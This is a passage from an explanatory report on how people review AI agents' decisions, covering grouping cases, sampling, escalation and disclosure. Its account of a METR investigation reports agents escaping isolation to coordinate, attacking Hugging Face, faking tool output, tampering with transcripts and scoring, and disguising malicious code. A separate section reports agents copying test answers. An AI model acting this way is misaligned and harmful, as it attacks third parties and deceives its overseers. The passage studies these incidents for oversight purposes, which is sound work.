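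One detail should worry anyone who plans to ask reviewers whether they checked the sources. In the group without hedges, people said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about 75% of the questions. The logs put the rate of clicking on a link at about 3%. (Both are model estimates, and some people may have counted reading the names of the sources.)

More detailed displays of doubt have done no better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people a similar set of medical questions. One group saw no uncertainty information, another a single score for the whole answer, a third a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth red shading on individual words. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

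The displays changed behaviour, though not for the better. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw the scored steps opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web less, even though they were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear diagram lets people judge reliability from the display itself. If so, reading the diagram felt like checking and took its place, but the scores weren't good enough for that, because language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The three displays also used different methods of estimating doubt, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

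Showing reviewers a contradiction may be more useful than showing them a score. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. A refund summary could put "too late" directly beside "28 days after delivery".

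None of these experiments tested a specific limit such as "support chat of 20 May not opened". My guess is that it would work better than a percentage, because the reviewer can act on it immediately.

### Police reports and the missing first draft

Police in the United States have begun to use software that drafts reports from body camera recordings. The best-known product is Axon's Draft One. An officer edits and signs the draft, and the report may later help to convict someone.

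Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a Draft One report that placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been. The prosecutor's office responded by refusing all AI-assisted narratives. Axon, which makes Draft One, requires officers to acknowledge the use of AI, but the acknowledgement doesn't have to appear in the report the court receives. Some police departments can't tell which of their reports began as AI drafts, because officers pasted the text into their usual forms.

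The dispute over Draft One is about what happens to the AI's original text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accuses the makers of deliberately designing it to obscure which parts of a report the AI wrote. If an officer says in court that the AI wrote a false sentence in a report, and nobody kept the first draft, neither the defence nor the officer's supervisor can check whether that is true.

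In October 2025, California's governor signed Senate Bill 524, now Penal Code section 13663. It requires police agencies to have a policy under which every AI-drafted report names each AI program used and contains the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it was given. Under the law, the draft does not count as the officer's statement.

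The California Legislature narrowed *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) before passing it. One earlier version would also have required a record of who made any changes to a report, and another would have required keeping every draft. Under the final law, a lawyer can compare the first draft with the signed report to see what changed, but not necessarily who changed it or at what stage.

California's law is strong on authorship but much weaker on sources and limits. It requires the footage to be identified but doesn't require a link from each sentence to the minute of video behind it, so a lawyer who doubts a sentence may have to watch the whole recording. It doesn't require any disclosure of limits, although the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, cites customer reports that Axon's product does worse in loud places and with long interviews. A line such as "two minutes of speech were inaudible"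 would give a court more information than the mandatory sentence does.

If a firm that handles refunds kept the first draft of each summary, it could see what its reviewers change, though not how carefully they read. Keeping the drafts would cost almost nothing.

### The European rule and its exception

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI-written text more lightly. Its Article 50, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

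*Beauty Is Human* (2026) notes that such rules are usually justified as a way to prevent deception. The exception fits that purpose because readers can hold a named publisher responsible for the text, whoever drafted it. But it also lets publishers avoid the label by having a person review the text, and outsiders might not be able to tell a hurried approval from a careful one. The publication rule would not cover most case summaries anyway, since a refund desk or a ministry writes them for its own staff.

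### Telling the person whose case it is

The people a summary affects most may never learn that it exists. According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, the Home Office has said it will not tell asylum applicants when it uses AI in their cases. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. They add that the Home Office has refused to disclose the instructions it gives the model, and that the tool does not appear in the government's public register of algorithms.

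Alsherif and Deen also report that the Home Office, replying to a parliamentary question, confirmed that it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook. To explain this, it referred to the projects' pilots. Alsherif and Deen respond that the Playbook was published in February 2025, before either of the Home Office's two asylum tools was fully in use.

The government's broader defence is that trained caseworkers make the decisions and must read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen counter that caseworkers don't have to verify the AI's text against the original. Both can be true, because a person can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

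If every caseworker read the transcript that carefully, the summary would be little more than private notes, which few people would expect a ministry to send to applicants. The comparison fails when a caseworker relies on the summary, because private notes are written by someone who has read the transcript.

A notice that AI was used would let an applicant or a lawyer ask questions, but it would have the same weakness as any label without further detail. A copy of the summary would be more useful because the applicant could correct it. She would need to receive it before the decision, in a language she reads, and someone would have to deal with her corrections. Across tens of thousands of cases, this extra work could take up much of the 23 minutes that each summary is supposed to save.

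The refund firm could do this much more cheaply by adding the notice to the short message it asks the customer to check: "An AI system summarised your request. We understand that your coffee machine leaks, that you first told us on 3 June, and that you would accept a replacement. Please tell us if anything is wrong or missing." The customer would probably reply that she first told the firm on 20 May.

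## When can similar exceptions be reviewed as a group?

A good summary makes one case quicker to review, but the same problem often turns up in hundreds of cases. The invented refund desk sends its reviewers 600 exceptions in a five-day week. Suppose that in 200 of these the agent recommends refusal and gives the same reason, that the customer asked too late. Reading all 200 in full would take nearly 67 hours, and if the cases really are alike, the reviewers would spend most of that time repeating the same work.

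A tool can group cases for reading or for deciding. If it groups them for reading, the reviewer decides the 200 late requests one by one but looks up the returns policy only once. Grouping them for deciding means she makes a single decision and the tool applies it to all 200. Nobody opens most of the cases, which saves much more time but is also dangerous.

### How a tool forms the groups

The simplest way to group exceptions is by a rule or a reason code. The agent attaches a code such as "too late" to each exception, and the tool sorts by code. This takes little work, and anyone can see why a case belongs to a group. But the code records the agent's conclusion. If the agent wrongly called the coffee machine request late, that mistake would put it in the group, and the reviewer would see only one more late request among 200. A rule that uses the firm's own records, such as "more than 30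 days between the courier's delivery date and the customer's first message", is safer.

A tool can also group cases by the likeness of their text. A language model first turns each customer's message into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. "It leaks" and "there's water all over the counter" end up close together although they share no words. The tool then measures the distance between each pair of vectors $x$ and $y$, often as

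$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Finally, a clustering method looks for crowded regions. DBSCAN, a common one, needs two settings, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A case with enough neighbours within the radius starts a group and its neighbours join. Any neighbour that has enough neighbours of its own brings those in too. Cases that no group reaches remain outliers.

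When a group is built by linking each case to similar ones, it can include cases that are quite unlike each other. Cases with similar wording can also differ in the facts that decide a refund, such as "it came on 6 May" and "it came on 6 April". The tool should compare the customers' own messages rather than the agent's summaries, because all the cases will look alike if the agent has summarised every complaint as "wants to return item".

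The most useful groups for finding an agent's mistakes come from its log. The tool compares cases by which date the agent took as the start of the 30 days, which records it opened and which searches returned nothing. It groups cases with the same pattern, regardless of what the customers wrote. A reviewer who finds that the agent wrongly counted from the order date in one case can then call up every other case where it did the same.

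A fixed list of steps covers only the causes someone anticipated. For other causes, a language model can read each trace and describe what went wrong, and a further step can group the descriptions. Docent, a tool for studying the records of AI agents, works this way. *Analysis Plans*, part of Transluce's documentation, gives the example of checking each transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist, then clustering the failures by root cause.

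Suppose that 12 of the 200 refusals are wrong (the numbers are invented). In nine of them, including the coffee machine case, the request is in time if the firm counts from delivery. In the other three, the customer reported a fault that the warranty covers regardless of the date. Grouping by reason code puts all 12 with the 188 correct refusals. A program that works out both dates finds the nine in seconds, and clustering the messages should put the other three with the rest of the complaints about faults.

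### What 30 clean cases prove

Suppose the firm has only the reason code. A reviewer draws 30 of the 200 cases at random, spends ten hours reading them in full and finds no error. If $K$ of the 200 refusals are wrong, the chance that her sample contains none of them is

$$P(\text{no errors in the sample}) = \binom{200-K}{30}\Big/\binom{200}{30}$$

| Wrong refusals among the 200 | Chance that a random sample of 30 misses them all |
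|---|---|
| 5 | 44% |
| 12 | 13% |
| 17 | 5.6% |
| 18 | 4.6% |

If her sample contains no errors, she can be 95% confident that at most 17 of the 200 refusals (8.5%) are wrong. If 18 or more were wrong, a sample of this size would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors. Such a sample would miss all 12 wrong refusals in the example about once in every seven or eight tries.

Reading more cases lowers the limit slowly. To get it to 5, she would have to read 78 cases and find no errors, and 78 is as many as all four reviewers can read in a day. To get it to 2, she would have to read 126 without finding an error. To be 95% sure that the group contained no errors, she would have to read 190 of the 200 and find none.

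The calculation assumes that she recognises every error she reads. If she recognised only 60%, the limit would rise from 17 to about 30. The limit also applies only to the 200 cases she sampled from. If next week's late requests join the group automatically, they need their own sample.

If she does find an error, the limit rises to 28, but the cause of the error matters more than the new limit. She should work out what went wrong, have the tool pull out every case with the same cause, and draw a fresh sample from the rest. Correcting only the one case and approving the others would ignore what she could learn from the error about the rest of the group.

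### The typical case and the odd one

A tool could save her those ten hours by showing only one typical case, perhaps the one nearest the centre of the group, but it would not show how many of the others are wrong. Even if one case were chosen at random and found clean, up to 190 of the 200 could still be wrong at the same level of confidence. A typical case doesn't support even that limit, because the calculation requires every case to have the same chance of selection, and a tool that picks the most central case will never pick one at the edge.

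A typical case can show whether the rule is right. If the agent had misread the returns policy in all 200 cases, any one of them would reveal the mistake. But a typical case is almost no help in checking whether the rule fits the other 199.

Even a large set of cases can mislead if somebody picked them for a reason. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated through an improvised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They initially worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion.

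To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to the transcripts they had. OpenAI later searched harder and found six, and its own larger check estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity. The investigators could not have worked out that figure by reading the 285 transcripts alone. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, and in a new random sample the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them.

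The tool should also show outliers first. The cases that fit a group worst are the most likely to need a different decision, and a reviewer who has just agreed with 30 similar refusals will be inclined to agree with the next one. She should be able to remove a case from the group and return it to individual review with one click, without giving a reason. If removing a case requires filling in a form but approving the whole group takes one click, reviewers will remove few cases. After each removal, the tool can show the cases most similar to it, since the reviewer's concern may also apply to them.

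Reading the outliers doesn't replace the random sample. If the reviewer reads 20 outliers and then 30 random cases from the other 180, and finds no errors, up to 15 of the 180 may still be wrong. Some errors also look ordinary. A customer whose parcel came late may have written the same two lines as everyone else, so her message wouldn't be an outlier.

### Security alerts

Computer security teams had this problem before they supervised AI agents. Their detectors raise an alert for every suspicious event, such as repeated login attempts, and a single event is often not enough to tell an attack from a forgotten password. *DEEPCASE*, a 2022 paper, proposed looking at each event together with earlier events on the same device and presenting related events as a single alert.

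The system uses a neural network to estimate how relevant each earlier event is to the latest one. It then combines these estimates with the events themselves into one vector per sequence and clusters the vectors with DBSCAN. An analyst labels a whole cluster instead of one event at a time, and the system can give the same label to later alerts that fall into that cluster.

Sampling is a poor safeguard when errors are rare and serious. DeepCASE's original test used 10.5 million alerts from a working security centre, with about 45,100 attacks among them, according to *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025). If each attack corresponded to one alert, about one alert in 230 would be an attack, and a random sample of 30 alerts would contain no attacks 88% of the time.

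DeepCASE has a different safeguard. It can decline to classify an alert and give it one of three rejection labels instead, for example when a sequence contains a type of event that was absent from the training data. A refund tool needs the same option, because otherwise it would have to put even the most unusual exceptions in the closest group, however poor the fit.

The 2025 case study also points out that the method assumes events with similar contexts are likely to deserve the same label. Every group decision depends on this assumption, but a skilled attacker has good reason to make an attack look like routine traffic, just as someone committing refund fraud has good reason to make a false claim look ordinary. The study adds that nobody had previously tested whether DeepCASE's explanations of its classifications were correct, although analysts would have to rely on them to learn why the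 system treated an alert as harmless.

A more recent survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), reports that methods that look for outliers without any labelled examples can flag an alert as unusual but can't distinguish a new threat from something new and harmless. Adding a few confirmed threats as examples helps to some extent. At the refund desk, reviewers should therefore read outliers early, but the tool shouldn't present them as probable mistakes, because most unusual requests come from people with unusual problems.

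### Appeals in batches

Evidence on grouping cases for reading comes from the Appeals Council of the US Social Security Administration, the last stage inside the agency for people contesting a decision on disability benefits. A wrong decision there can cost someone their income. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the council's staff and a group of data scientists clustered pending appeals, using data that analysts had entered in electronic forms, and handed them out in small batches of similar cases.

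The agency had interpreted the law as forbidding special units for particular types of case, so the same employees handled the same cases in the usual way. Only the order changed, and each appeal still got its own decision.

Ray and Sklar (2019), in *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program*, report that batching similar cases reduced processing time by nearly 12% and improved the quality of the work by 7.5%. They expected batching to help because people can repeat a line of thought more quickly when similar cases follow one another.

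Both had been senior executives in the agency, and they give the two figures without a comparison group or a definition of quality. Ray also co-wrote the later chapter, so the two accounts aren't independent. The chapter's wording is more careful. It describes a project that ran for a limited time and "appeared to" save time and reduce the need to redo faulty cases.

A saving of 12% would be worth about 8 hours on the 200 late refunds, while approving the whole group after a clean sample would save more than 56 hours, a difference that anyone under pressure to clear a queue will notice. The gain in quality, if real, is more interesting, because most ways of speeding up review aren't expected to improve quality. It is plausible, since someone who reads ten similar appeals in a row may notice what is different about the eleventh, but she may also stop looking for differences. Glaze and colleagues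 write that nearly all the errors the office found were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right result, and working through a batch makes such shortcuts easy to pick up.

Ray and Sklar also describe a programme in which this kind of drift seems to have happened. Statistical models picked out claims that experienced attorneys might be able to grant without a hearing, and the attorneys then decided each one. It worked well at first. Later, checks on the attorneys weakened while managers pressed for more decisions, and the number of claims granted this way rose from several thousand a year to 54,186 in 2010. The additional awards weren't necessarily wrong. But when a tool gives reviewers a batch of likely approvals and nobody samples the results, the reviewers can end up approving the cases as a group, even if nobody intended that.

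The Appeals Council's office handled this risk better in another project. It predicted which pending claims were likely to succeed so that staff could deal with them sooner, but it didn't show the predictions to the people deciding the claims. That was wise, because the model predicted awards in 10% of cases when the average rate was 2.5% to 3%. A group's name can also give away a verdict. For the refund reviewer, "first message more than 30 days after the order" is a better name than "too late" because it states a fact that she can check.

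### Sorting agents' records by the thousand

People who develop agents now use grouping to find out how their agents fail. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a version of Docent that divides failures into smaller and smaller groups until each is specific enough to act on. It then produces a report that cites every run behind each claim, so users can open any run in a group, including those the tool didn't choose as examples.

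Broad groups need subdividing because they mix different problems. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) reports a Docent analysis of 2,184 runs from a collection of 25,000. One finding was that agents take shortcuts. In one run, an agent found the test's own dataset through a web search and took the answer from it. In another, an agent that had to reproduce a paper's results failed to process a file and gave a fixed value instead. A developer could prevent the first shortcut by blocking a website, but that would not prevent the second. These examples show that Docent finds real problems, but not how many it misses.

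Wijk and colleagues describe grouping on this scale in more detail. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, spread over some 1.2 million entries because they had cut the files into pieces. The investigators first used simple text patterns to sort the entries into types such as questions, results and file fragments. About 82,000 entries matched none of the patterns, and the investigators left these uncategorised because looser patterns might have miscategorised more entries.

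These types gave little idea of what the agents were trying to do, and most messages made no sense out of context. So a language model went through the transcripts, picked out the important messages and noted what the agents were doing when they wrote or read them. An AI agent drew up a list of 56 kinds of work, and another model assigned each message to one of them. The list was too fine for this model, which was bad at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the program that scored the test, so the investigators merged the two in their charts.

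The three researchers acknowledge that they had to take much of their AI analysts' work on trust, because the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check in six days. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A refund tool could have the same weakness if a language model reads the agent's reasons before naming the groups.

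The groups also depended on what the investigators thought to ask. An early search for deception missed the agents that had faked the output of their own tools. A later search specifically for tampering led to at least 96 cases in which it had succeeded.

This was probably still the right approach for an investigation, since nobody could have read that much by hand in the time available. A message in the wrong category makes a chart slightly less accurate, but a request in the wrong group at the refund desk could cost a customer £240.

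### Denials signed in batches

The best-known example of deciding cases as a group comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to their report, a program compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If the test or treatment isn't on the list, the claim goes into a batch of denials for a company doctor to sign.

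Former employees said that the doctors signed without opening the patients' files. One recalled that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to internal documents, the doctors issued more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna denied one claim for a $350 blood test. The patient, a physician, had bone pain, and the test confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

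Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct codes. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care.

Two members then sued in a federal court in California. They allege that doctors can reject claims "in batches of hundreds or thousands at a time" and so avoid the individual review that the law requires, HealthLeaders reported. Other lawsuits followed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* describes one in which the plaintiffs argue that Cigna's policies promise a decision by a medical director, who in practice takes no part in the review. One plaintiff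 withdrew her case. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the California suit, arguing that the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. These are the two sides' arguments, not court findings, and they don't establish how many of the denials were wrong.

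Even if the reports are accurate, there is a serious argument for the system. Alan Muney, the doctor who led its development, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would take many more doctors. Opening the file would add nothing if the list were enough to decide a claim. But Cigna denied the blood test as "not medically necessary", and whether a test is necessary depends on the patient. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, also block some claims automatically, but for wrong codes and not on medical grounds.

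Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would, which makes appeals a poor way to find errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong and that patients with a wrong denial appealed no more often than the rest. Patients would not appeal 28,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials. A congressional letter that ProPublica later reported on cited a reversal rate of about 80% for Cigna's refusals to approve treatment in advance. That rate can't be applied to PxDx, because the claims are different and people who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't. Cigna could have got a usable estimate of the PxDx error rate by having doctors who hadn't signed the denials read a few hundred randomly chosen files in full.

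The refund desk can use the same distinction between facts in a database and judgements about one person's case. Once a manager has decided to count the time limit from delivery, the nine requests that fall within it can be approved together. At worst, the firm pays for a few returns it could have refused.

A group refusal needs more care, because a mistake harms the customer, who may not complain. It is defensible for requests where the courier's record shows delivery more than 30 days before the customer's first message and a search of all her messages finds no mention of a fault, provided that a reviewer has also read the outliers and a random sample. Complaints about faults should not be refused as a group, though the firm might send them all to one person who knows the machines. The firm should tell every refused customer how to object, and a reviewer who took no part in the group decision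 should read each objection in full.

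## When should a case go to a specialist, and to which one?

If the refund firm sends all complaints about faults to one person who knows the machines, it is escalating them. It has chosen which cases leave the ordinary queue and who gets them, and either choice can be wrong. Escalating too few cases leaves hard ones with people who will misjudge them, while escalating too many takes up specialists' time with cases that anyone could have settled.

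### Six triggers and how each one fails

| Trigger | Example from the refund desk (invented) | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent reaches different answers in different runs. | An agent that makes the same mistake in every run gets a high score. |
| High stakes | The refund is above £500. | Price is a poor measure of harm. A £30 kettle that gives off sparks stays below the limit. |
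| Unfamiliar case | A hotel returns 12 machines from one order. | Unusual facts can hide in an ordinary message, and many unusual cases are harmless. |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different delivery dates. | The agent notices conflicts only between records it has opened. |
| Fixed rule | Suspected fraud always goes to the fraud team. | The rule covers what its author foresaw, and a dishonest customer who learns the limit can stay under it. |
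| The reviewer's doubt | She isn't sure that limescale can cause this leak. | A convincing summary removes the doubt, or she is too busy to act on it. |

An agent that is confidently wrong can get past all six at once. In the coffee machine case, the agent counts the 30 days from the order, and if it does so every time, its confidence is perfect. It finds no conflict because it never opened the support chat of 20 May. The refund is only £240, no rule mentions leaks, and the request looks like hundreds of others. That leaves the reviewer's own doubt, which isn't dependable. With the combined Magentic-UI interface, people were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones.

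Adding triggers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three triggers catches half of the agent's errors. One error in eight gets past all three if they work independently, but half still get through if they all rely on the same misread date.

Some triggers should therefore use information that the agent didn't produce. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the courier's delivery date with the customer's first message and refer any case where the agent's count of days differs. The customer can also ask for a person, and she knows things about the leak that aren't in any record. Some errors will still trigger nothing, so the firm still needs its random sample of settled cases.

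### Comparing the agent, a reviewer and a specialist

Low confidence is the oldest of these triggers in machine learning research. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace it to work from 1970 on "rejection learning", in which a model hands over the cases it is unsure about. They credit Madras and colleagues (2018) with the main objection, that this ignores how well the person who receives the case will do. A confidence threshold helped in the fact-checking experiment, where people handled the hard cases better than the AI did. It barely helped in the later study by Xu and colleagues, where people did worse than the AI on such cases.

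Madras and colleagues instead proposed "learning to defer", in which the system learns when to decide a case itself and when to hand it to a person. Its training takes into account the person's errors as well as the system's. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that the original training method may not find the best rule, even with unlimited data, and proposed a method that does.

In its simplest form, the rule gives each case to whoever is most likely to be right. A firm also has to consider how much a mistake would cost and what it pays for the review. Let $e_j$ be the probability that candidate $j$ gets the case wrong, $L$ the loss if that happens, and $c_j$ the cost of having $j$ decide. The firm should choose the candidate with the lowest

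$$\text{expected cost}_j = e_j L + c_j$$

In an invented example, the agent errs in 12% of cases about faults and costs nothing, a generalist reviewer errs in 6% and costs £5, and a specialist errs in 2% and costs £40.

| Loss from a mistake | Agent | Generalist | Specialist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £6.00 | £8.00 | £41.00 | Agent |
| £240 | £28.80 | £19.40 | £44.80 | Generalist |
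| £2,000 | £240.00 | £125.00 | £80.00 | Specialist |

In every 100 cases, the generalist prevents six mistakes that the agent would have made, so it is worth paying her £5 per case when a mistake would cost more than about £83 (£5 ÷ 6%). The specialist prevents another four for an extra £35 per case, which is worth paying when a mistake would cost more than £875 (£35 ÷ 4%).

The rule is easy to abuse because the result depends on what the firm counts as a loss. A firm that wrongly refuses a £240 refund keeps the money, so if it counted only its own losses, it could set $L$ near zero and let the agent decide everything. $L$ has to include the customer's loss and any danger. The sparking kettle could start a fire, so that case should go to a specialist even though the kettle cost only £30.

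The calculation also holds only if the firm knows where to send a case before anyone has read it. More often, a generalist reads the case and then decides whether to refer it, so a referred case costs £45. The extra money is well spent only if the generalist can tell which cases she would get wrong.

For example, when the loss is £500, cases go to the generalist under the rule, at an average cost of £35 each. Suppose she may refer one case in five to the specialist. If the referred cases include two thirds of those she would have got wrong, and the specialist errs in 5% of them, the average cost falls to £28. If she chooses at random, and the specialist errs in the usual 2%, the average cost rises to £39, although the specialist does the same amount of work.

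### When the specialist is busy

Alves and colleagues point out that if one expert is better than everyone else, a rule without workload limits sends that person every case. Suppose 25 exceptions a day at the invented firm have a possible loss above £875, but the specialist can decide only ten. He should get the ten with the largest possible losses. If the smallest of those is £2,000, the limit has the same effect as raising his cost from £40 to £85 a case, because at £85 he would be worth using only for possible losses above £2,000.

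Planning to fill his whole day is unwise, however, because cases arrive in bunches and some take longer than expected. In the simplest model of a queue, a specialist who can finish $\mu$ cases a day and receives $\lambda$ a day on average keeps each case for

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}\ \text{days}$$

If specialists can handle ten cases a day, a case takes half a day on average when eight arrive daily, a full day when nine arrive, and two days when 9.5 arrive. A few unnecessary referrals can therefore delay all the others.

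When there are several specialists, sending each case to the one who is best at it can be a mistake. In this invented example, a technician and a fraud investigator each have time for one more case. The table gives the expected loss from mistakes.

| Case | Technician | Fraud investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking machine with a faded receipt | £20 | £30 |
| Machine with a hose that somebody may have cut | £25 | £90 |

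The technician is better than the investigator at both cases. If the leaking machine comes first and goes to the technician, the investigator gets the cut hose, and the total is £110. Swapping the two cases reduces the total to £55, so the firm does better if it waits a little and assigns cases in batches.

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud detection company Feedzai, built a system called DeCCaF that does this. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right about each case. Another estimates how likely each human expert is to be right about it. A solver then assigns all the cases at once. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if case $i$ goes to decision-maker $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $K_j$ be the number of cases $j$ can take. The problem is then to minimise

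$$\sum_i \sum_j a_{ij}\,e_{ij}\,L_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i a_{ij} \le K_j$$

The cost of review drops out of the formula because the firm pays its staff anyway, and their time becomes a limit instead.

The operator sets the limits $K_j$ when using the system, so it can change them if an expert is ill. The researchers also advise against a popular training method in which the AI specialises in the cases it will keep. That AI would be weakest on the cases it normally passes on, and it would have to decide those when the experts were away.

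In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. The simulation was fairly realistic, since the analysts' errors depended on the features of each alert. But simulated analysts don't get tired or start to distrust the system, and 8.4% is a modest gain. A refund desk with two specialists could probably get most of the benefit from a list of who handles what and a look at the queue each morning.

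### What if the firm is wrong about its experts?

The weak point in all these calculations is the error rate $e_j$. If the specialist actually errs in 5% of complaints about faults instead of 2%, his fee is worth paying only for losses above £3,500. A firm relying on the 2% figure would pay him £40 to decide cases with losses between £875 and £3,500, even though a £5 reviewer would have a lower expected cost.

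A firm could easily make that mistake. If it has checked 100 of the specialist's decisions and found two errors, his true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and at 7% he would be worse than the generalist.

The figures may also be biased. Specialists get the hardest cases, so a good specialist can have a higher error rate than the generalist who refers cases to him. A firm that compared the raw rates would conclude that it should stop using him. It would make the opposite mistake if it treated his decision as correct whenever he and a reviewer disagreed, because his error rate would then be zero by definition.

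Better training methods don't remove this problem. Alves and colleagues report that Mozannar and Sontag's method misjudged how likely the expert was to be right, and later researchers had to correct it. DeCCaF can learn from data in which only one expert has decided each case, which is all that most firms have. It uses a single model for the whole team so that it can learn about each expert from the others' decisions too.

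But if every suspected fraud has gone to the same person, the firm has no direct evidence of how well anyone else would handle these cases. It could send a small random share of the less serious ones to other people, and have someone who has seen neither decision check some of the results.

### A hierarchy of AI agents

The higher levels of an escalation system can also consist of AI agents. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) copies the hierarchy of a hospital, with language models playing roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. A program chooses the roles that a case needs and assigns them to three tiers. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether to escalate.

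One yes is enough to propose moving the case up to the next tier, which can refuse it and send it back with comments. At the end, another agent combines all the opinions into a decision. The system can't add a new kind of expert partway through, so a case that turns out to need a cardiologist won't get one unless the program chose one at the start.

The system did better than most alternatives on five tests of medical safety. On one of them, a set of triage dilemmas, it scored 62.0% and the next best method scored 57.1%. The right answer to each dilemma is the one that fits a given ethical attitude to sharing scarce care, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system diagnoses.

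Removing the first tier lowered safety the most and removing the third lowered it the least, but this comparison is a little unfair because the first tier had three agents and the third had only one. A better test varied which tier had the strongest models. With the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above, the system was nearly as safe as with the strongest models everywhere. The reverse order was less safe. This makes sense, because a case that the first tier wrongly settles never reaches the stronger models above it. Many organisations give the first reading to their newest staff and save their experts for the end. Tests on AI agents don't establish that the result holds for people, but if it does, some of those experts should move to the first reading.

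The system could also ask for a human, and it often did so when its agents were more than 90% confident in their risk ratings. Most of these cases were rated high or critical. An agent can be almost certain that a case is dangerous, so a system that asked for a human only when it was unsure would have handled such cases without one.

When clinicians gave the system feedback, its accuracy on triage scenarios rose from 40% to 60%, which is good evidence that the clinicians knew something the agents didn't. Testing whether the system asks about the right cases would require a separate comparison between help on the cases it chooses and help on randomly chosen ones.

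### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing escalation on real patients under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement lets Doctronic use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for 192 common drugs. The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

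The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and then asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

A case can reach a doctor in three ways. The system refers it if the records conflict (for example, if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose), if the case is too complex, or if the patient may have a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can refer any renewal, and the agreement requires Doctronic to mark every renewal as the work of an AI system. This design is better than a confidence threshold alone because patients and pharmacists can send a case to a doctor even when the AI is confident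 but wrong.

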